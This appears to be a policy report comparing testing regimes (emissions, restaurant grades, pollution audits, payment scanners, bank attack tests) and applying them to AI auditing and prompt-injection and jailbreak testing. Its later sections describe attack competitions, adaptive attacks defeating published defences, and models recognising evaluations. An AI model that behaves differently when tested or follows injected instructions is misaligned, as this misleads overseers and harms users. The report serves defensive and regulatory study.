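|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below the limit, except on the mountain road (about 10 times) |

Ordinary explanations did not fit these results well. The cars' diagnostic systems showed no faults. The road tests started with a warm engine, when emissions are normally lower than after a cold start. The BMW showed that a diesel car could meet the limit in ordinary traffic. Even so, Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. They identified the cars only by letters and warned that three vehicles were too few to support general conclusions.

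Publishing the results in May 2014 did not end the deception. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. The Air Resources Board tested updated cars the next spring and still found high emissions on the road. The board and the EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the high emissions. Independent measurement had exposed the problem, as the EPA acknowledged in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), but Volkswagen admitted the cheating only after regulators threatened its future sales. It did so in September 2015 and later said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

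A car can also pass the laboratory test and pollute on the road without illegal software, because a manufacturer can tune the engine for the test's gentle driving. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 road trips by 15 diesel cars, totalling 6,400 kilometres, and found average nitrogen oxide emissions about seven times the European limit. *An Assessment of Emissions from Light-Duty Vehicles using PEMS* noted in 2014 that the European Commission was already planning to add road tests, so the scandal sped up a reform that was under way.

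Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass a test on public roads with portable equipment as well as a revised laboratory test. The driver follows no fixed pattern of speeds, so the road test is harder for software to detect. The first version allowed a car to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, or 168 milligrams. Regulators later reduced the multiple to 1.43, or about 114 milligrams. Part of the allowance covers the lower accuracy of portable equipment. The rules still define the temperatures, altitudes and driving styles allowed on a valid trip, so manufacturers can design cars around those conditions too.

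### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant grading has long been the standard example of successful disclosure. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. A month later, the county voted to give each restaurant a card showing its hygiene grade. From January 1998, restaurants in areas that adopted the rule had to display their cards in the window.

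In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie compared inspections, sales tax records and hospital admissions before and after the change. They found that grading raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before grading began, a restaurant's hygiene score had no detectable effect on its revenue. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

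The hospital figures mattered most, because inspectors could have raised scores just by grading more generously. They also persuaded other governments. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) that nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted grading after the original study appeared. Officials and commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates that the researchers identified.

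Ho and colleagues initially accepted the finding and wanted to build on it with a randomised trial in Seattle. But hospital admissions there varied so much by chance that even a 20% reduction would have been hard to detect. To find out why the effect had been so clear in Los Angeles, they collected hospital data for 1983 to 2009, whereas Jin and Leslie had used data for 1995 to 1999. They also collected the illness reports that California law requires from doctors and laboratories, which include many patients who never go to hospital.

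The new data showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California just before the original study period. Its main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing and vaccination, and the outbreak was fading when grading began. Ho and colleagues give these salmonella cases per 100,000 people for Los Angeles and neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants:

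| | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 25.2 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County | 24.8 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles in 1998, the first year of grading, and by about 41% in Orange County. Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so it had no similar decline. Comparing Los Angeles with the whole state therefore made grading look effective.

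Ho and colleagues confirmed this with a placebo test. They reran the original model as if the other southern counties had introduced grades and Los Angeles had not. The model estimated that these imaginary grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 24 to 27%, the same range as for the real grades in Los Angeles.

They also found an error in Jin and Leslie's model. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a second comparison, to remove general changes in hospital use. But they assumed that outside Los Angeles, food-borne illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend, when the two moved in opposite directions. In both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California, food-borne admissions fell by roughly 20% after grading began and other digestive admissions rose by roughly 9%, so grading made no visible difference.

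The original model used one average trend, a fall of about 5%, for both food-borne and other digestive admissions in the rest of Southern California. Relative to that average, food-borne admissions in Los Angeles seemed to fall by 15 points and other digestive admissions seemed to rise by 14 points. Together, these two errors created an apparent reduction of about 28%. With separate trends, the estimated effect is close to zero.

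Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, accepted that Los Angeles had not differed significantly from the rest of Southern California, but suggested that grading might have improved hygiene across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) consider this unlikely in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. Because Los Angeles had more than 20,000 restaurants and inspectors visited each one only once or twice a year, an effect should have grown gradually and appeared in Los Angeles first. The outbreak is the better explanation, because admissions fell by similar amounts throughout the region and the decline had begun in 1994.

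The reanalysis could have missed a modest health benefit from restaurant grades. With Southern California as the comparison, the margin of error for mandatory grading runs from about 18% fewer hospital admissions to 22% more.

Ho and colleagues also did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. Other research suggests that customers do respond to hygiene information. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in San Francisco with the review site Yelp. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning reduced it by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to get another.

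However, the grades can be unreliable. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure rules, summarises the main problems as inconsistent scoring between inspectors in New York and grade inflation in San Diego. If nearly every restaurant gets an A, customers cannot use the grade to choose between them.

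### What an AI security rating would need

The dangers in a car crash do not change in response to test results, but attackers look for weaknesses in AI systems. An attack that nobody had thought of in March may be common by June. Euro NCAP can make its tests harder every few years, but AI security tests would need new attacks much more often, and each result would need a date.

The test must also resemble the harm it is meant to prevent. An AI developer that trains its model to refuse a published list of jailbreaks is like a car maker that strengthens only the driver's side. Testers can keep some attacks secret and choose attacks at random, as IIHS does when it picks the side for its roof test. They should also test complete products, because a model that resists jailbreaks in a chat window may still follow a malicious instruction in an email it reads as an agent.

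Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run differently during them. Some AI models can also detect that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result even if nobody programmed them to.

A rating works only if buyers see it and care about it. Large organisations can demand test results before they sign a contract, but smaller customers need something as simple as the grade in a restaurant window. Ratings are also likely to do more against prompt injection, which usually harms the customer, than against jailbreaks, which mostly harm other people, as diesel exhaust does. A legal minimum standard is a better way to deal with jailbreaks.

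Testing outside the laboratory should be easier for AI than for cars, because a tester needs only an ordinary customer account. But Volkswagen sold each model for years with much the same engine, while an AI developer may change its model every week, so a test result may describe a version that customers no longer use. Testers would have to sample products continuously and record the version each time, and developers would have to disclose when they change a model. A regulator would also need the power to act on a bad result, as California and the EPA did when they withheld approval from Volkswagen's next models.

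## Independent testers in pollution control, card payments and banking

Many testing requirements let a firm choose and pay the private company that tests it. The tester has a reason to be lenient, because a client who gets a bad report can hire someone else next year. Studies of online shops, websites and Indian factories suggest that many testers give in to this pressure or do too little work to find problems. A trial in India showed that changing how testers are hired and paid can remove most false reports. Bank regulators in Britain and the European Union use a more demanding test, in which professional attackers try to break into a bank's working systems.

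### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

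Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their two-year randomised trial covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories. About half continued to hire their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
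- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees that covered the work and a small profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. They called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

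Near the end of the trial, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants that had hired their own auditors, and found widespread false reporting. For particles from boiler chimneys, these auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, while the back-checks found that only 41% did. The auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% of back-check readings fell in that range. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose that range, because it shows compliance without being low enough to raise suspicion.

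Across all pollutants, the back-checks found 56% of readings within the limit at these plants, while the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher. Under the new arrangement the gap shrank to about five points, a reduction of roughly 80% in false reports. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

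About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new arrangement than at the others. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one common measure of organic pollution in waste water, it was 203 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged without further treatment. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations in that measure would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

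However, the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts and often remained above the limit. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where they were likely to lead to a serious penalty. The size of the average reduction depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

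The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced the first three together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors were not randomly assigned. The trial also lasted only two years, and back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

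### Security scans for online shops

Companies that handle card payments must meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, maintained by a council that Visa, Mastercard and other card companies set up. Its 12 main requirements cover areas such as network security, access control and the protection of stored card data. US federal law does not require compliance, but shops must show that they comply in order to keep the bank accounts through which they accept cards.

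Most shops do this by filling in a questionnaire about their own security and passing a quarterly scan, in which another company's software probes their website from outside. Only businesses with more than a million card transactions a year may also need an on-site audit. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) found that a scan could check the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the most comprehensive questionnaire.

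In April 2019 there were 97 approved scanning companies, and each shop could choose among them. A strict scanner gives its customers more work and may lose them to a more lenient competitor. To see how thorough the scans were, Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop with 35 security flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. They ordered scans from six companies, fixed only what each one demanded and had the shop scanned again until it passed:

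| Scanner | Price per year | Approved by the council | Flaws found (of 29) | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| B | $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| C | $2,995 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| D | $495 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| E | $236 | No | 16 | 20 |
| F | $804 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six companies certified a shop that still had serious flaws. Price was a poor guide to quality. Scanners C and D used the same scanning system and produced the same results, although C cost six times as much.

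Some of these failures were technical. None of the scanners detected that the shop sent login details over an unencrypted connection, or that attackers could use its login forms to send commands to its database. Four general website scanners also missed most such flaws in the researchers' tests, so better incentives alone might not have helped. But all six companies found that the shop's database was open to the internet, and four certified the shop anyway, against the council's guidelines. That looks like leniency, though the study did not test whether the four companies did this to keep customers.

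Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 gentler checks on 1,203 real websites that accept cards, and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. They assumed that these sites had passed their scans, since banks require it, but did not confirm this. The sites were also harder to break into than the 86% figure suggests. The most common flaw, failing to check that code loaded from elsewhere was unaltered, affected 63% of sites and takes some effort to exploit. Only 5% had left a database open to the internet, and 14% sent sensitive information without encryption.

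The council does test scanning companies on flawed websites of its own before approving them. It told the researchers that it keeps changing these sites so that companies cannot learn the answers. It also said that it warns or removes companies after feedback from their customers, but a customer that passed too easily has little reason to complain.

### Privacy seals on websites

A voluntary certificate can mislead people if the least trustworthy companies are the keenest to get it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied about half a million popular websites, some of which displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe. Of the sites with the seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, for example because they sent large amounts of junk mail or offered spyware, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it. TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year, relied mainly on the sites'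 assessments of themselves and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusions of an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. This does not explain why certified sites did worse, but Edelman's measure is open to criticism. It came from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board included Edelman, and it covered junk mail and harmful downloads rather than the privacy rules that TRUSTe enforced. A site could follow all those rules and still count as untrustworthy. Edelman's defence is that users treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct.

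A rival seal, BBBOnLine, evaluated applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a business association that handles customer complaints. Only three of the 287 BBBOnLine-certified sites in the study (1%) were untrustworthy, but with so few sites, the difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance. The process was slow, and few sites took part. BBBOnLine had issued 631 certificates when Edelman counted them, and it later stopped accepting new applicants.

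### Attack tests on banks

Bank regulators use a test that is much harder to pass with paperwork alone. Britain's programme, CBEST, began in 2014 and covers banks, insurers and other companies that the financial system depends on. The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial companies selected by regulators to undergo these tests, normally at least once every three years.

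The Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, divides a test into four phases, and the European tests follow much the same order. In the first phase, a small group inside the company agrees with the regulator on which important services to cover, such as payments, and hires the testers. Almost nobody else in the company knows about the test, not even the security staff who would have to stop a real attack.

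Next, a threat intelligence company works out who might attack this bank and how. It might conclude that a criminal group would break into a software supplier and use the supplier's access to reach the payment system. The testers then secretly carry out such an attack on the bank's live systems. Under the EU rules, this phase lasts at least 12 weeks, so the testers can move slowly enough to avoid setting off alarms, as a skilled intruder would.

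Afterwards, the testers and the bank's defenders replay steps of the attack together to find out which ones the defenders missed and whether a different response would have stopped them. The bank then writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the regulator follows its progress. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) advises companies to check that each repair reduces the risk, and to deal with underlying causes as well as individual faults.

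The bank still chooses and pays its testers, but under stricter conditions than those for a factory in Gujarat or an online shop. CBEST testers need accreditation from CREST, an industry body. The Bank of England strongly encourages companies to use a different provider for each test, and regulators ask for an explanation if they do not. DORA allows some companies to use their own staff as testers, but at least every third test must be done by outsiders. The largest banks must always use outside testers. In every case, the threat intelligence must come from outside the company.

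The testers' incentives are also better. These tests have no pass mark, so a bank does not need a clean report to stay in business, and testers who break in have shown they are good at their job. A bank could still try to keep its weakest systems out of the test, which is one reason for the regulator to help decide the test's scope.

Testers continue to find basic weaknesses. In 13 CBEST tests in 2025, they exploited weak passwords, unpatched software and passwords that staff kept in spreadsheets. Some help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) described many of the same problems and added that some companies detected the testers but could not contain them. *Regulators publish 2023 cyber findings* (Radmore, 2023) lists similar concerns for the year before. The repeated findings suggest that lessons from tested companies spread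 slowly to the rest. They do not mean that the tests achieve nothing, because each yearly report covers whichever companies took part and does not follow the same ones over time.

There is little causal evidence that these tests reduce breaches. Regulators select the most important institutions for testing. These institutions attract more attackers and spend more on security than others, so comparing them with untested companies would be misleading. Serious break-ins at such institutions are also rare, and the detailed results of each test are confidential. The main argument for testing is that it finds weaknesses a real attacker could use.

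### Auditing AI developers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent audits of companies that develop the most capable AI models. Auditors would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including how it protects its model weights and uses models internally, because a model can do harm or be stolen before its release.

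The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, from AI Assurance Level 1 to Level 4. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At Level 2, auditors need more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI generally and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at Level 3 or 4.

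Auditors would need access to the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, and its staff. Published information is not enough, since a company can leave out bad results. But this access creates a security risk, because thieves could steal the developer's secrets from the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. AI tools could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Each audit would state the conditions under which its findings hold and would lapse when those conditions changed, for example after an update to the model.

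Independent auditing of AI is difficult because there are few detailed standards to audit against and few people qualified to do the work. Brundage and colleagues accept that both problems are urgent and propose developing the standards and the profession together, starting with audits that are already possible. An auditor can check a company's specific claims even without an industry standard, and several organisations can combine their expertise on one audit. Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme for auditors and a body to supervise them, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of US listed companies. Proposed US legislation would go further and license AI auditors, while EU rules already call for outside evaluators in some cases.

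This is a reasonable way to begin, but checking a company's own claims gives the company a reason to keep them vague. Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so stand to benefit from demand for such testing.

Accreditation alone is unlikely to keep auditors honest or thorough. In one study, four scanners approved by the card industry's council all certified a shop with known weaknesses. A supervisor of AI auditors could use the same method, giving auditors a system with known weaknesses and counting how many they find. It could also send a second team to repeat a random sample of real audits, as researchers did with pollution audits in Gujarat. To check how well a developer protects its model weights, it could require a covert test attack like those used on banks.

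The conflict of interest may be stronger in AI than in Gujarat. AI has only a handful of leading developers, so an auditor that loses one as a client could lose much of its income. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving to or from a developer, and work under standard terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but none of their eight recommended next steps would stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors.

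A regulator could instead collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself. Yearly reassignment would probably be too frequent, because auditors need time to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason. The fee would also have to cover the cost of the work, unlike the price of an ordinary audit in Gujarat.

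## Attack tests on AI models and agents

Attack tests on AI systems usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make a model or agent do something its developer or operator forbids. The same model can score 0% in one test and 79% in another, depending on how persistent the attackers are and which tools the model can use.

### Two public competitions

In spring 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan held what was then the largest public attack competition on AI agents. Its sponsors included several AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 leading models in 44 simulated jobs, such as a shopping assistant that must not buy a gun for a 14-year-old. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than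 62,000 succeeded. They got every model to break every policy they targeted.

Those totals mean that about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The same paper gives a higher average rate, 12.7%, apparently because it counts user sessions, which can include several attempts. By that count, attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, and attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time.

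The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. One attack per policy was enough to break 20% to 60% of policies, depending on the model, and ten were enough to break nearly all of them on most models. These figures are high partly because every attack had already worked on some model, but criminals can also reuse successful attacks.

Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o, but its resistance to attack did not improve in proportion. A testing requirement that applies only above a certain model size may therefore miss some of the least secure systems.

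*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second Gray Swan competition, held in late 2025 and limited to prompt injection. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and did not reveal it in its final reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded (3.2%). The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

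Capability again predicted security poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. The overall attack success rates in the two competitions were similar, at 3.4% and 3.2%, but they cannot be used to judge whether security changed, because the models, scenarios and definitions of success all differed.

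Participants in the second competition knew more than most real attackers would. They could read the agent's conversation with its user and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. However, they could plant only one message, so the results are weak evidence about longer attacks.

### Success rates in 2026

Anthropic publishes detailed attack results for its Claude models. The figures below come from VentureBeat, VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and TechFeed:

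| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026), coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Up to 200 | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026), web browser | 1 | 31.5% (0.5% with safeguards) |
| Opus 5 (summer 2026), web browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
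| Opus 5, Gray Swan's benchmark | Up to 15 | 2.0% |

The results for Opus 5 are a large improvement over those for Opus 4.8. On the same Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. But the benchmark draws on a set of 1,130 attacks, so it doesn't measure resistance to new ones.

Buyers cannot easily compare these figures with those of other developers. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on one type of connection to outside services, and gives a robustness score, where higher is better.

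The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes tests that the company Reflection ran on Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. Reflection planted a single fixed message in material that the agent read. The attack succeeded in 3.1% of 949 trials on one set of tasks and 3.6% of 560 trials on another. When Reflection added a short instruction to ignore commands in outside material, the rates fell to 0.3% and 0%.

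Reflection also hired Gray Swan to test Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. In prompt injection, cyber attacks, influence operations and general misuse, individual attempts rarely worked, but the attacker still succeeded in most scenarios. In biology and chemistry, it succeeded in fewer than half. Gray Swan used different agent software from Reflection's for the prompt injection tests, so the repeated attempts may not fully explain why their results differed.

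Attack success rates can also be far higher in tasks that these tests do not cover. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), researchers hid instructions in industrial documents that language models processed for tasks such as customs classification and quality control. The attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). Those meant to falsify the model's output succeeded 74% to 97% of the time, depending on the task. A browser agent's score of zero is therefore weak evidence that an AI system reading specification sheets in a factory would resist such attacks.

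By late 2026, the best-defended agents resisted nearly all the recorded attacks in these benchmarks, but a persistent automated attacker could still break a newly released model in most scenarios.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks, but an adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

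For example, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that give the model extra instructions or reminders, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained on examples of prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters that screen text for attacks, and 71% of the time against the fourth.

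Keeping the workings of one defence secret helped only a little. Attackers who did not know how it worked beat it 76% of the time, compared with 95% for those who did. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selection of scenarios, while the more than 500 human participants in a competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

These tests were demanding because Nasr and colleagues allowed a great deal of computing power and their automated attacker could see how confident a filter was in its decision, which a real attacker might not. They tested whether a defence could be broken, not what resources an attacker would need. Those resources matter to a regulator, however, because a filter that stops amateurs still prevents some harm, and Nasr and colleagues also consider filters useful for this purpose.

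A fixed test can also hide differences between models. Reflection tested whether 13 models would take harmful actions for a malicious user. In the fixed test, which placed each model at a prepared decision point, eight models never complied. In the adaptive test, where an automated user adjusted its requests over up to 15 turns, the same eight complied in 4.4% to 37% of cases. The adaptive test was also scored more strictly, since it could count a partial step towards the harmful goal as a failure. Still, a regulator who saw only the fixed test would have seen no difference between these eight models.

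A testing rule must therefore define a system as robust only if attackers of a stated skill, who know the defences and can revise their attacks, break no more than a stated share of scenarios within a stated number of attempts. Blocking a given list of attacks is not enough. Even if a system meets this definition, other attackers might still break it.

### How many attempts a test needs

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier attempts. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 63% chance in 100.

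The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude when every attack fails. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no successes in 300 attempts can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. When no attack succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

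By this rule, Beam's zero successes in 560 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%. At that rate, a company whose agents met 1,000 such attacks a day could still suffer about five successful ones daily. The zero for Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios is compatible with up to about 2.3% of comparable scenarios being breakable. Both limits apply only to attacks like those tested.

Real attempts are not independent, however, so a tester cannot calculate the result of 100 attempts from the result of one. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a Gray Swan test with strong attacks, the model's failure rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been about 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

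The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. If attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the rest, the average rate is 1%, and the formula predicts that 100 attempts at each scenario will break 63% of them. They would actually break about 87% of the weak half and none of the strong half, or 43% overall.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who finds something that works will use it again. The three Claude models in the second Gray Swan competition had overall attack success rates between 0.5% and 1.3%. But when Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had already succeeded against a Claude model, at least half worked on it again.

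Attacks that succeeded against one model often worked on others too. The researchers' sample included 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, and these succeeded against the other models at rates from 44% to 81%, depending on the model. One participant wrote a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A test with average attackers may therefore be a poor guide to what happens once one talented person publishes a method.

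### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, so they could behave differently in tests than in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability, called evaluation awareness, in 12 models. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models in the study.

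The measurement has limitations. About 11% of the variation in the models' judgements of real conversations depended on which AI model had written the replies, which is irrelevant to whether the conversation was a test. A model that can recognise a test when asked may also not consider the possibility unprompted, or may not act on it.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

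If a model suspects that it is being tested, an attack test could overstate or understate its security. The model may be more cautious than usual, which would make it look more secure than it is. Li and colleagues point out that it may also behave worse if it believes its actions have no real consequences.

Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. For its prompt injection tests on Beam, Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions instead of inventing tasks. Researchers can also intervene inside the model. In one experiment, they trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. Outside testers need access to the model's internals to do this, and a rule could require the developer to provide it.

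Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of evaluation awareness with every safety result. This would warn readers when a test is easy for the model to recognise, though it would not correct the result.

### How tests wear out

The benchmark from the 2025 competition became outdated within about a year. When it was new, ten attacks were enough to break nearly every policy on most models. By August 2026, TechFeed reported that a newer benchmark had replaced it because Claude models resisted almost all the attacks in the old one.

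Part of this is real progress, but developers also learn from the attacks. After the second competition, the organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models. This helps the developer fix weaknesses but makes those attacks a poor test of its next model.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model this ageing by giving each test item a usefulness of φ(θ − c) × (1 − z). θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models, and φ is a function that is highest when the two are equal. z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers or their models have been able to learn the item. If z is 0.6, the item keeps 40% of its usefulness.

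The formula is an assumption about capability tests rather than a measurement, but the same reasoning applies to attack tests. A buyer cannot learn which model is safer from an attack that succeeds against all of them or none of them.

Esposito and Zhang propose keeping current test items secret but publishing how the test works, what qualifications its writers have, how the organisers check for leaks and how close the best models are to a perfect score. They also want the organisers to be independent of the companies they test, since a company can gain as much by influencing what goes into a test as by improving its product. The newer Gray Swan benchmark does not fully meet this second condition, because Anthropic helped to develop it, along with the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also compares Chinese and US models.

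When test attacks are kept secret, developers cannot see which weaknesses to fix. A regulator could show a developer the successful attacks after each test and then replace them. This requires a steady supply of new attacks, and Gray Swan now repeats its competition several times a year. Esposito and Zhang expect good test items to become more expensive as models improve, so mandatory testing needs continuing funding.

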